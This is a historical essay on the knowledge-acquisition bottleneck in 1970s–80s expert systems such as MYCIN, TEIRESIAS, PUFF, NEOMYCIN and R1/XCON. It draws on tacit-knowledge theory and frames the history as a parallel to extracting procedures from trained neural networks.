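# Tacit expertise and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck: what expert systems suggest about extracting procedures from trained networks

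## Expert systems and the problem of getting knowledge into them

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying stored knowledge about one field, usually written as if-then rules. Researchers built the early ones in the 1960s and 1970s in fields such as chemistry and medicine, and companies began building their own in the 1980s. Programming these systems proved easier than getting the knowledge to put in them. Specialists did their work well but could not fully state the rules behind it, so transferring their expertise to a program was slow and left gaps. Engineers called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

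Neural networks present a similar difficulty. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on many examples, rather than from rules that someone wrote. It can do a task very well even though no one, including the people who trained it, has a written procedure for that task. Anyone who wants such a procedure is in roughly the same position as the engineers of the 1970s who questioned physicians and chemists. Those engineers' successes and failures give some evidence about what to expect from a network, though how good the evidence is depends on why the experts' accounts were incomplete.

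### Rules, facts and an inference engine

*Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (Vlaanderen, 1990), a survey from Erasmus University Rotterdam, divides an expert system into two parts. The knowledge base contains the rules and a database of facts about the current case. The inference engine is a general procedure that matches the facts to the rules and draws the conclusions that follow.

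A made-up system for cars that will not start shows how the parts work together. It has three rules:

- Rule 1: if the battery is flat and the charging system works, then advise recharging the battery.
- Rule 2: if the starter motor is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
- Rule 3: if the battery warning lamp stayed off during the last drive, then the charging system works.

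Suppose the driver has typed in one fact, that the starter motor is silent. The inference engine uses backward chaining, starting from a possible conclusion and working back to the facts that would support it. (Forward chaining starts from the known facts and works towards whatever follows from them.) The goal here is "advise recharging the battery", which is the conclusion of Rule 1. The rule's conditions are that the battery is flat and the charging system works. The database contains neither fact, so the engine makes each one a new goal.

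Rule 2 concludes that the battery is flat if the starter is silent, which is already in the database, and the headlights are dim, which is not. No rule concludes that the headlights are dim, so the program prompts the driver, who answers that they are. The program adds this to the database, concludes that the battery is flat, and moves on to the charging system. Rule 3 leads to a question about the warning lamp, and the driver answers that it stayed off. Both conditions of Rule 1 now hold, so the program advises recharging the battery. Because each step uses a rule that somebody wrote, the program can also print the chain of rules to explain its advice.

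Suppose the battery terminals have corroded. A bad connection can also silence the starter and dim the headlights, so the three rules still lead to the wrong advice, which is to recharge the battery. A mechanic would have looked at the terminals when she opened the bonnet. If she did not mention this habit when asked how she diagnoses a dead car, the system has no rule for it, and improving the inference engine will not add one.

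### The knowledge engineer's work

A knowledge engineer draws knowledge from an expert and encodes it for the program. The name comes from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist. The interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces him as the "father of expert systems". Feigenbaum recalled in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that when he described one of his programs to the British researcher Donald Michie in 1968, Michie called it "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum thought the phrase clever but unpronounceable, and shortened it to "knowledge engineering".

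Engineers usually worked in a cycle of interviewing, encoding, testing and revising. Vlaanderen describes this cycle, following a standard 1983 textbook edited by Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues. The engineer first learns the field's vocabulary from textbooks or an opening interview. In later interviews, the engineer directs the conversation but takes the role of a student. The engineer asks basic questions: what a solution looks like, which data the expert starts from and which the expert infers, whether the subtasks and strategies have names, and what situations get in the way of a solution. Some engineers also had the expert think aloud while working on a problem, then analysed the transcript.

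The engineer next writes the answers in a formal representation, such as if-then rules, and builds a prototype as early as possible. An early prototype keeps the expert interested and provides something definite to correct. The engineer runs it on varied and difficult cases, which reveals missing and contradictory rules, and returns to the expert after each failure. In the car example, a stalled car with corroded terminals would be such a case. When the program recommends a recharge, the mechanic objects and states the rule she had left out.

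In Feigenbaum's description of the job, the engineer also has to rethink the design if growing knowledge makes the original software break down or become intolerably slow. The engineer should also leave the user some control over the finished program, in case the user has an insight during a real problem that nobody drew out earlier. This provision is sensible, and it implies that the interviews will have missed something.

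### Feigenbaum's argument of 1977

In the first decades of artificial intelligence, many researchers would have thought it beside the point to question one specialist at such length, since they were looking for general methods of reasoning that would work in any field. Feigenbaum's group had taken a different approach since 1965 with DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments into which a molecule breaks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the world's first expert system. According to Feigenbaum, people in 1967 usually asked what DENDRAL's good chemistry had to do with AI.

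Ten years later he answered that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only very secondarily from the generality and power of its inference method. Programs, he wrote, must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". Part of his support came from a 1971 paper in which he, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg had observed that people, the best general problem-solvers known, perform weakly outside their own specialities, so that a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

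The engineering record is better evidence than the comparison with people. Feigenbaum's colleagues removed the rules from MYCIN, a program that dealt with infectious diseases, and reused its inference engine in PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders. Since the same engine served two branches of medicine, the difference between the programs was their knowledge. But both programs made diagnoses, and the engine's method, backward chaining, suits diagnosis, so the example does not show that any engine would work for any task.

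Feigenbaum offered the point as a hypothesis from experience. Vlaanderen puts it more strongly, repeating the 1983 textbook's view that expert knowledge is necessary and nearly sufficient for building an expert system. King puts it more mildly, writing that intelligence depends on explicit knowledge of a domain as well as on general inference. Even King's version implies that acquiring knowledge is a large part of building an expert system.

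In the 1977 paper, Feigenbaum described this knowledge as mostly heuristic, meaning good guesses and good practice where facts and rigour are lacking. He said much of it is private because the expert is unable to share it, not because he is unwilling: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." As evidence, Feigenbaum pointed to the doctorate and the medical internship, and asked why these long apprenticeships would exist if the masters' knowledge were in the textbooks.

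Apprenticeships would be useful even if masters could dictate everything they knew, because they give practice and let a profession control who enters it. Feigenbaum's contrast between experts who are unable to share their knowledge and experts who are unwilling to also partly reflects where he worked. Vlaanderen notes that in academic projects the expert belonged to the team, received credit in the published papers, and afterwards went back to his own job. In the 1980s companies began to build expert systems, openly intending to replace their experts at least in part. Those experts had jobs and prestige to lose, and may have withheld some of what the companies' engineers failed to obtain. Feigenbaum's chemists and physicians cooperated, so their cases are better evidence of what an expert cannot say.

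More optimistically, Feigenbaum wrote that a second party, or sometimes the expert himself, can bring this private knowledge to light by carefully and painstakingly analyzing a large number of highly specific problems. Working through many specific problems matters most, because a person who cannot list the rules of a job may still be able to say what is wrong with the answer to a particular case, and enough such corrections build up a set of rules. Feigenbaum did not say what share of the private knowledge would emerge this way, or how anyone would know that the work was complete.

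Later writers who cite Feigenbaum sometimes omit this part of his argument. Vlaanderen's introduction, for example, credits him with recognizing the importance of knowledge and identifying the bottleneck, but does not mention the remedy. Feigenbaum was describing an expensive job that people know how to do, but without the remedy he appears to have found a limit on what experts can pass on.

### The bottleneck

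Vlaanderen reports that most articles on knowledge acquisition cited either Feigenbaum's 1977 paper or the 1983 textbook for the statement that acquiring knowledge is the bottleneck in building expert systems. In the manuscript *Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1980) called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck of the whole field. The two statements are consistent if "bottleneck" means a slow and costly stage. Patient work with an expert can succeed and still be far too slow for an industry that wants hundreds of systems.

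Vlaanderen took the bottleneck metaphor literally, as a tangled mass of information that the engineer must draw through the narrow neck of a bottle and sort into the compartments of a different container. She then separated several mismatches between people and programs that the word covered. People use what they know without putting it into words, while a program needs it in words or symbols. Experts explain themselves in ordinary language, which is difficult to turn into formal rules. They also leave out whatever they presuppose, because they normally talk to colleagues or trainees who already share the field's vocabulary and general principles, and a program begins with none of it. Finally, she doubted whether it was fruitful to compare people and machines piece by piece, since they solve problems in such different ways.

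These problems need different solutions. A better notation helps with formalising ordinary language, but it can't recover a step that the expert never mentioned. More interviews may recover that step, but not if the expert can't put it into words.

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had tried to ease the bottleneck by replacing the human go-between. Vlaanderen's diagram of the building process shows three possible intermediaries between expert and program: a knowledge engineer, an intelligent editing program that the expert uses directly, or an induction program. In rule induction, an algorithm derives explicit rules from examples with known answers, so the expert need only supply the answers. Meta-DENDRAL, an early example from Feigenbaum's own laboratory, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra this way. Vlaanderen's survey describes some thirty automated tools, and a bibliography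 published in April 1989 has more than 400 entries. Vlaanderen still saw no real breakthrough in method and thought the bottleneck remained.

### Three meanings of "tacit"

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit before engineers needed a term for it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was the face of an acquaintance, which we can pick out among thousands, usually without being able to say how. He also mentioned a method the police had recently introduced, in which witnesses put together a likeness from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses can choose the right nose even if they cannot describe it, much as an expert who cannot list rules can still correct a wrong diagnosis.

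Writers on expert systems took over the word "tacit", and it came to cover three situations that are worth keeping apart.

Some knowledge has simply *not yet been said*, like the mechanic's glance at the terminals. She has never had a reason to mention it, but she can state it in a sentence once somebody asks the right question or shows her the right case.

Other knowledge is *hard to say*. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of tilt, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist could report this, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. But a physicist can write the rule down. The performer is a poor source for such a rule, and someone who studies the performance may do better.

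Finally, some knowledge may be *impossible to say*, meaning that no statement of usable length, by the expert or anyone else, would reproduce the performance. This is by far the hardest of the three to establish. A successful extraction rules it out, but a failed one is only weak evidence for it, because a better method might have worked.

Vlaanderen shows how easily these meanings are confused. She defines tacit knowledge as knowledge "that cannot be represented at all", but almost immediately adds that the expert can put it into words when asked explicitly. Both cannot be true of the same knowledge. Feigenbaum's position is more definite. If experts cannot state what they know but someone else can uncover it, then their knowledge is either not yet said or hard to say. Polanyi's dictum is compatible with all three meanings.

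Only cases can show why it was difficult to get experts' knowledge into programs. Each case can be examined for how much of a skilled performance somebody could turn into explicit steps, by what method, and whether a person or another program could then follow them. If experts had merely not yet said what they knew, patient questioning should have brought their programs close to their own level. If the knowledge was hard for them to say, rules that an algorithm learned from examples should do better than rules that the experts dictated. If it was impossible to say, explicit rules should either fall short of the expert or grow too long and strange for anyone to use. The same possibilities apply to a trained network, but researchers have a large advantage in studying one. If they have a copy of the network, they can read every number inside it and run it on as many cases as they like, which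 no knowledge engineer could do with a physician.

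## MYCIN and PUFF: rules obtained by questioning experts

The rules for MYCIN and PUFF, two medical programs that shared an inference engine, came from the usual cycle of interviewing experts, testing and revising. Researchers then compared both programs' answers with those of specialists, which gives some measure of how much persistent questioning of experts can achieve.

Physicians often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism causing an infection. So MYCIN inferred the likely organisms from the patient's history and early test results, then recommended drugs effective against them.

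### A rule and its certainty factor

Feigenbaum's colleagues at Stanford used Rule 200 to show how people entered knowledge in the original 1974 version of MYCIN. In slightly simplified wording, it reads:

IF
1. the culture came from the blood,
2. the organism is gram-negative,
3. it is a rod,
4. it is anaerobic, and
5. it probably entered the body through the gastrointestinal tract,

THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that the organism is a bacteroides.

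Condition 1 is the source of the sample. The next three describe what the laboratory can see before identifying the organism: it does not hold a violet dye in a standard test (gram-negative), is elongated, and grows without oxygen. Condition 5 is the physician's judgement about how the infection began. Bacteroides are common gut bacteria, so that judgement makes them more likely.

The .9 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The user typed 9 when the program prompted for a figure from 1 to 10. MYCIN printed a phrase with each number, such as "weakly suggestive" evidence for .3 and "definite" for 1.0. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that many of these numbers mixed two judgements, although they look like probabilities. In rules that rested on a causal argument, the number also reflected how important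 it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

Experts found it harder to supply these numbers than to rank the evidence. The team had expected them to write each new rule without looking at the others, but some wanted to see similar rules first, largely so that they could rank the new evidence against the evidence in those rules.

### Correcting a wrong diagnosis with TEIRESIAS

The cycle of interviews and tests worked for MYCIN, but it was slow. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that let the expert correct MYCIN without going through a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session.

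MYCIN has just named two likely organisms for a patient with a bloodstream infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert disagrees. *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list, and two other organisms, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*, should be. The session then runs as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS starts with the organism that should not have appeared and displays the rule that produced it, Rule 184. If the organism's category is unknown, and it is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (.3) for *Pseudomonas*.
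2. The expert accepts the rule but says its first condition should have failed. MYCIN should have known the category, which is Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have reached that category. One is for meningitis in infants up to about two months old, and the other is for infections that began in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither fits this patient, so a rule must be missing.
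4. He types one in. If the patient has primary bacteraemia (a bloodstream infection with no known source elsewhere in the body) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS works from keywords and turns his two conditions into four, so he edits its version until it matches what he meant.
5. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with the existing ones. Most rules about category that mention the infection and the site also mention where the organism entered the body. The program offers to add that condition, with the gastrointestinal tract as the value because that is the entry for this patient, and the expert agrees. He turns down a second suggestion, for an extra conclusion.
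6. He types a short reason for the change, and TEIRESIAS reruns the case. *Pseudomonas* has gone. The two missing organisms have appeared as well, because another rule needed the category before it could infer them.

Davis contrasted this with asking an expert outright what the program should know about a patient. The expert would have to search everything he knows with nothing to prompt him, and guess which parts a program would lack. By the end of step 3, he only needs a rule that concludes "Enterobacteriaceae" and applies to this patient. The facts of the case limit the possible conditions, and he has just seen two similar rules. Davis thought this would help most in fields that have no unifying laws, where an expert may be putting a piece of knowledge into words for the first time.

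Commercial developers had a similar experience. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff describes the work of Expertech, a British company that sold software for building expert systems. When a new combination of circumstances led a prototype to a wrong conclusion, the expert would often state a rule at once, without apparent thought, involving factors the engineer had never heard of.

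Davis's session is weaker evidence than it looks, because he staged the error. He deleted an existing rule from MYCIN and then played the expert who put it back, so he already knew what was missing. The session shows how the method works, but not how often a physician would find a rule that he had never stated. The infectious disease specialists who worked on MYCIN never used all of TEIRESIAS routinely, although the Stanford group considered the experiment highly successful and built much of the program into later tools.

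Learning from errors also has a limit that better software would not remove. People discover a missing rule only when they try a case where its absence changes the answer. The same applies to a missing condition, such as the one TEIRESIAS added in step 5. The expert's rule would have repaired this case without that condition, so the rerun alone would not have revealed the omission. TEIRESIAS suggested the condition based on a pattern in other people's rules.

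### How MYCIN compared with specialists

The team first evaluated MYCIN on bacteraemia, with encouraging results. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, thought that study was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient.

The team designed the next comparison to remove the first problem. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, fungal, tuberculous and bacterial disease. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The human participants had no time limit and could use textbooks.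 The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that a computer had written some of them. Each judge first chose his own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

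| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

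MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The ten prescribers differed significantly as a group (p < 0.01), as expected when the student scored 30 per cent, but that result does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. With ten cases, it is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as they did.

Disagreement among the judges explains much of why the score was only 65 per cent, which sounds low for a specialist's work. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted to add a second one and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

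The program was built largely by questioning experts and reached their level, as one would expect if their knowledge had merely been unsaid. But its knowledge base also drew on published case series and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals, and it could have matched the specialists' scores by being more thorough, even if it lacked some of their judgement. Yu and colleagues credited some of its success to a thoroughness that no specialist has, since it went through the risk factors systematically every time and never overlooked a rare disease. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for a single patient with tuberculous meningitis.

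MYCIN also started from a summary of findings, after physicians had examined the patients and decided what to record. If part of the physicians' skill lay in noticing things at the bedside, the comparison did not test whether anyone could turn that part into rules.

### PUFF and its 55 rules

PUFF had an even narrower task. At the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, patients with suspected lung disease breathed through a tube connected to an instrument that measured the volume and flow of air. PUFF used these measurements and a few facts from the patient's record, such as age and smoking history, to write a diagnostic report for the referring physician. The report stated whether the lungs were normal, how severe any disease was, and which type it was likely to be.

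One PUFF rule treats four findings together as strong evidence (.9) for emphysema. The patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, and the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood. Total lung capacity is at least 110 per cent of the predicted value, and the percentage of that capacity left after breathing out fully is at least ten points higher than predicted. Feigenbaum reported in 1977 that no medical textbook recorded PUFF's rules. Engineers had extracted them from one lung specialist by working through 100 cases, which they had chosen to cover the range of diseases.

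As rules emerged, the engineers added them to the program and ran more cases. The gaps and contradictions sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from his rules. His surprise suggests that he had thought his account was more complete than it was. If the engineers had interviewed him without running his rules, neither side would have had much reason to doubt his account.

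The finished set had 55 rules. The team tested PUFF on 150 cases not used in the interviews and compared its diagnoses with an expert's. Agreement ranged from about 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the disease and on whether a one-degree difference in severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time.

Agreement with the expert is the right measure of how much of his skill he could make explicit, and in PUFF's case that was nearly all of it. It does not prove that the diagnoses were right, since PUFF would have copied any mistakes he made.

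### Why some elicitation was quick

D'Agapeyeff reports an even faster exercise, in which Expertech persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. Once they concentrated on explicit rules, they found they could agree on a draft for each condition, though the drafts were far from complete. D'Agapeyeff concluded that elicitation need not be a serious problem if the experts are motivated, and he dismissed the common picture of experts as inarticulate and quickly bored. He had software to sell, and he acknowledged that the evidence for his company's successes was mainly anecdotal.

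Motivation probably did matter. The general practitioners found the exercise instructive, and D'Agapeyeff thought a project was very probably doomed if its expert had joined on a manager's orders. He also argued that people hold much of their practical knowledge in a form they can readily put into words, because for most of human history they have passed on skills by talking as well as by demonstration. Physicians, for example, routinely explain cases to colleagues and trainees, so the general practitioners already had names for the symptoms and conditions in their rules.

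PUFF was also quick to build for other reasons. Its inputs were mostly numbers from an instrument, so the specialist never had to describe how a patient looks or sounds. The engineers could also reuse MYCIN's inference engine. In MYCIN's early years, much of the work had gone into rewriting the program to handle new kinds of knowledge, and some into rethinking how it should approach a problem. The 50 hours for PUFF don't include the work the group had already done to learn how to represent a diagnosis.

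The general practitioners also had an easier goal, because their drafts didn't have to match a physician on new patients. D'Agapeyeff called refining such material a separate and substantial task. He observed that general practitioners with a queue in the waiting room seem to reach a first diagnosis using surprisingly few rules, then use many more to check it against the symptoms. Experts in general know many such checks and seldom volunteer them. A weekend's work could easily produce the few rules behind the first diagnosis and miss most of the checks.

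### What MYCIN's rules left out

A program can give good advice from rules that would make a poor textbook. William Clancey discovered this when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. If the rules contained the experts' knowledge, a student should have been able to learn diagnosis from them. One of the rules that he analysed, Rule 535, shows why this did not work. Slightly simplified, it reads:

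IF
1. the infection is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

THEN there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

Only the fifth condition is evidence for the two bacteria, though a student would naturally read all five that way. The first three determine when the rule is relevant, and their order matters. MYCIN checked conditions from top to bottom, so it established whether the patient had meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then looked for particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible diagnostic strategy, but no rule stated it. Swapping conditions 1 and 3 would have changed the course of the consultation without changing the rule's meaning. Condition 4 avoids a pointless question by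 assuming that children are not alcoholics.

The rule also doesn't include a reason why alcoholism should point to *Diplococcus*, but Clancey supplied one. The bacterium normally lives in the mouth and throat. A heavy drinker may inhale throat secretions into the lungs, and from there the bacterium can travel through the blood to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences, so the bacterium can grow when it arrives. A physician could follow this argument easily, but MYCIN's knowledge base did not contain it, or even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

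Clancey called the plan for ordering goals *strategy* and the reasons behind a rule *support*. He placed *structure* between them, meaning the classifications that let a general plan apply to a particular disease, such as the division of its causes into common and unusual ones. MYCIN's rules incorporated all three without stating them. The program was even harder for a student to learn from because some of its behaviour had no medical reason. When several rules bore on the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroid treatment because Rule 535 came before Rule 543.

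MYCIN still did well on the meningitis cases, but the missing reasons matter when a case falls outside what the rule's author had in mind. Another rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that in 1975 he knew what every word of this rule meant but could not see why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this can also see when to break the rule, because stained teeth are better than death from an infection that only tetracycline would cure.

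Clancey's other example was a real outbreak. Unusual winds carried a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it began causing meningitis in people who had not been to the valley. Someone who understands how the disease spreads can immediately account for these cases, but MYCIN could not do so with its rules.

### Why the reasons were missing

The rules lacked reasons partly because their format had no place for them and the authors saw no need to record them. But Clancey found that physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed when he asked them to. Others justified the rules so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. He suggested that the steps between evidence and conclusion stay the same from one patient to the next, so a physician does not need to go through them each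 time.

Asking an expert about a particular rule could still bring out some of the reasoning behind it. MYCIN's rule for the protein level in spinal fluid was a table of five ranges, with several certainty factors in each. Clancey graphed the table and found a simple pattern. An expert explained that he thought of viral infection below 40 and of bacterial, fungal or tuberculous infection above 100. He then said more generally that a low value suggested an acute process and a high one suggested something severe or long-lasting. He based both on the fact that infection in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates protein production. His account, which the table had hidden, became simpler as it became more general.

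Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make this kind of knowledge explicit throughout. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for. NEOMYCIN separated medical facts from general instructions for diagnosis. One instruction was to pursue a disease's unusual causes, if any, after the common ones. For bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the organisms labelled "unusual causes" and considered each in turn. It asked whether the patient's defences were weak in general before it asked about a low white blood cell count, as an efficient physician would.

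So the physicians had simply not stated at least some of what MYCIN lacked. Some was hard for them to state, but Clancey could find it by comparing hundreds of rules and consulting medical science. The physicians' failure to justify a rule was therefore poor evidence that it had no justification.

Clancey did not think MYCIN's builders should simply have written the reasons into the diagnostic rules. Often nobody can observe the intermediate steps of an infection, and physicians tend to infer how an organism entered the body only after they have decided what it is. A student who worked through the whole causal account for every patient would be slow. The short rules suited ordinary cases, while the causal account was more useful for learning the rules, checking a diagnosis, or handling an unusual case.

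By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that knowledge engineering simply transferred knowledge out of experts' heads. That year he pointed out another drawback of making a procedure more explicit. NEOMYCIN had an instruction to ask general questions before specific ones. If an engineer replaced it with the exact conditions that seem to justify it, such as that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare, the program would need data on how rare each finding was and whether the physician was in a hurry. It would also no longer ask the general question in other situations where it might have helped.

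## R1: a commercial system whose rules kept growing

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC called it XCON and began using it regularly in manufacturing in January 1980. PUFF needed only 55 rules, but R1 had about 250 in its first version in 1979 and 6,200 by 1987.

### Configuring a VAX

DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of its systems were one of a kind. For the VAX-11/780, the first machine R1 handled, customers could choose from about 420 components. Some orders left out a part that another part needed, or combined incompatible parts. Before R1, DEC's technical editors checked the orders and drew up instructions for the technicians who assembled the machines. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs but failed.

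R1 took a customer's order, added any missing parts and produced diagrams showing where each component went and how to connect it (McDermott 1980, *R1*). It checked the order for serious problems, filled the processor cabinets, filled the expansion cabinets, assigned panels, laid out the machine on the floor and chose the cables.

The constraints were detailed. For example, one type of box holds a row of five small backplanes, which are racks of slots for circuit boards. A large backplane can usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those positions draw power from different voltage regulators. One regulator serves the first two positions and the other serves the rest, and all the boards in a backplane must use the same regulator.

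Rules suited this task because R1 could build a configuration one step at a time. It worked forwards from the parts on the order, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. If R1 placed the parts in the right sequence, each decision affected only the parts still to come, so a rule had to check only a few features of the configuration so far. Fitting boards into boxes was an exception, because a promising arrangement could run out of space. Even so, R1 found an acceptable arrangement at the first attempt for 18 of the 20 orders that McDermott analysed. The inputs were also as convenient as PUFF's, since an engineer can look up a component's size, voltage and power consumption.

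R1's programming language, OPS4, made exceptions easy to add. One rule put an available power supply in the cabinet for any module that needed one. Another installed both a power supply and a particular regulator, but only if the module was a unibus adaptor, which connects certain peripherals, and the regulator was available. When both rules applied, OPS4 ran the one that matched more facts, so the special case overrode the ordinary one.

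### How the exceptions emerged

McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics of configuration and studied two manuals. The experts could easily describe the subtasks and their order. Within each subtask, they tended to say what they normally did and then add an "unless". He therefore asked for the usual action first and then pressed them for exceptions. They typically assured him they had mentioned everything relevant.

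The first version handled simple orders but made many mistakes on complex ones. When the experts saw its output, they looked at McDermott strangely and asked how the program could have done that. Most of the conditions they had left out were not obscure, and they usually seemed obvious once explained. McDermott conceded that he might not know how to push the experts for them, but he thought it more likely that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes the conditions hard to recall when given only the actions.

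McDermott then relied on correcting errors, as the builders of MYCIN and PUFF had done. He found the rule behind a mistake and asked what the expert would have done instead, and how the expert would have known to do it. Sometimes the answer depended on information R1 already used, and McDermott could copy the rule and add a condition. More often it depended on information R1 had not used, so he also had to write rules to collect it.

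In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott recalls guessing in spring 1979 that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had three times as many rules, about 750, because special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He had also written two subtasks as fixed routines rather than rules because the experts swore they had told him everything about them, which turned out to be false.

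The experts could state most of this knowledge when they saw a relevant mistake, so it had merely gone unsaid. But the configurers may never have had some of it. In a formal test in late 1979, 10 of R1's 12 mistakes concerned finer details than human configurers worked out. Presumably the technicians settled these details during assembly, in which case more patient questioning of the configurers might not have produced the missing rules.

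### Rule counts and accuracy

The figures up to 1980 in the table below come from McDermott. The 1984 rule count comes from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, and the 1987 entry comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The 1986 accuracy figure comes from *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of university teaching notes.

| Date | Rules | Performance |
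|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Correct on simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Met a target of 75% of orders correct |
| October–November 1979 | About 750 | 12 mistakes in 50 orders |
| April 1980 | 772 | All but 9 of more than 300 orders acceptable |
| June 1980 | About 500, after a rewrite | No separate figure |
| December 1980 | About 850 | Problem reports on about 40% of orders since May |
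| About 1984 | 2,500 | No figure |
| 1986 | No figure | 95–98% accuracy |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Satisfactory |

The problem reports from 1980 are hard to reconcile with the success rate of about 97 per cent reported that April. Many of them did not concern the rules, which explains part of the discrepancy. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and confusion by the person reporting. If each order produced at most one report, wrong or missing rules affected about 16 per cent of orders.

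During those months, DEC also extended R1 to all its assembly plants in the United States and to a second VAX model, and the average order became more complex. Many people at DEC were disappointed, because they had expected R1 to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly soon after the test. McDermott concluded that R1 had still been inexperienced when it passed, because it had been given only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

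The growing number of rules is a poor measure of how much the experts had left out. When McDermott's group rewrote the program in 1980, they eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying strategies. Most of the other reductions came from removing tests that had proved unnecessary and using a more convenient language. Between June and December, the program gained about 350 rules, but only about 100 of them supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The rest gave R1 new abilities, such as following a customer's special instructions and planning the floor layout.

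### A long tail of rare rules

McDermott's records for 20 orders show that R1 used its rules unevenly. Leaving aside the rules for printing results, an average order used 44 per cent of the rest. About a third fired on every order, and another third never fired. McDermott suspected that nearly all of the unused rules would have fired over 200 orders.

A small test can easily miss rules like these. Suppose a program lacks 100 rules, and each order has an independent 1-in-500 chance of needing each one. A test on 50 orders has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing any given missing rule, so it should reveal about ten of them. After an engineer adds those ten, the program will still make errors on about one order in six, because those orders need at least one of the other 90.

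DEC also kept changing its products, and no expert in 1979 could have stated a rule for a component that nobody had designed yet. Some rules don't follow from the hardware at all. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a later program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. Some of its rules expressed the marketing department's restrictions, and others made the products easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. Even an engineer who understood the equipment perfectly would have had to be told about those rules.

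So R1's builders could never call its rules complete. McDermott wrote that experts are finished only when they are dead, and he worried that R1's supporters at DEC did not realise it would always make mistakes.

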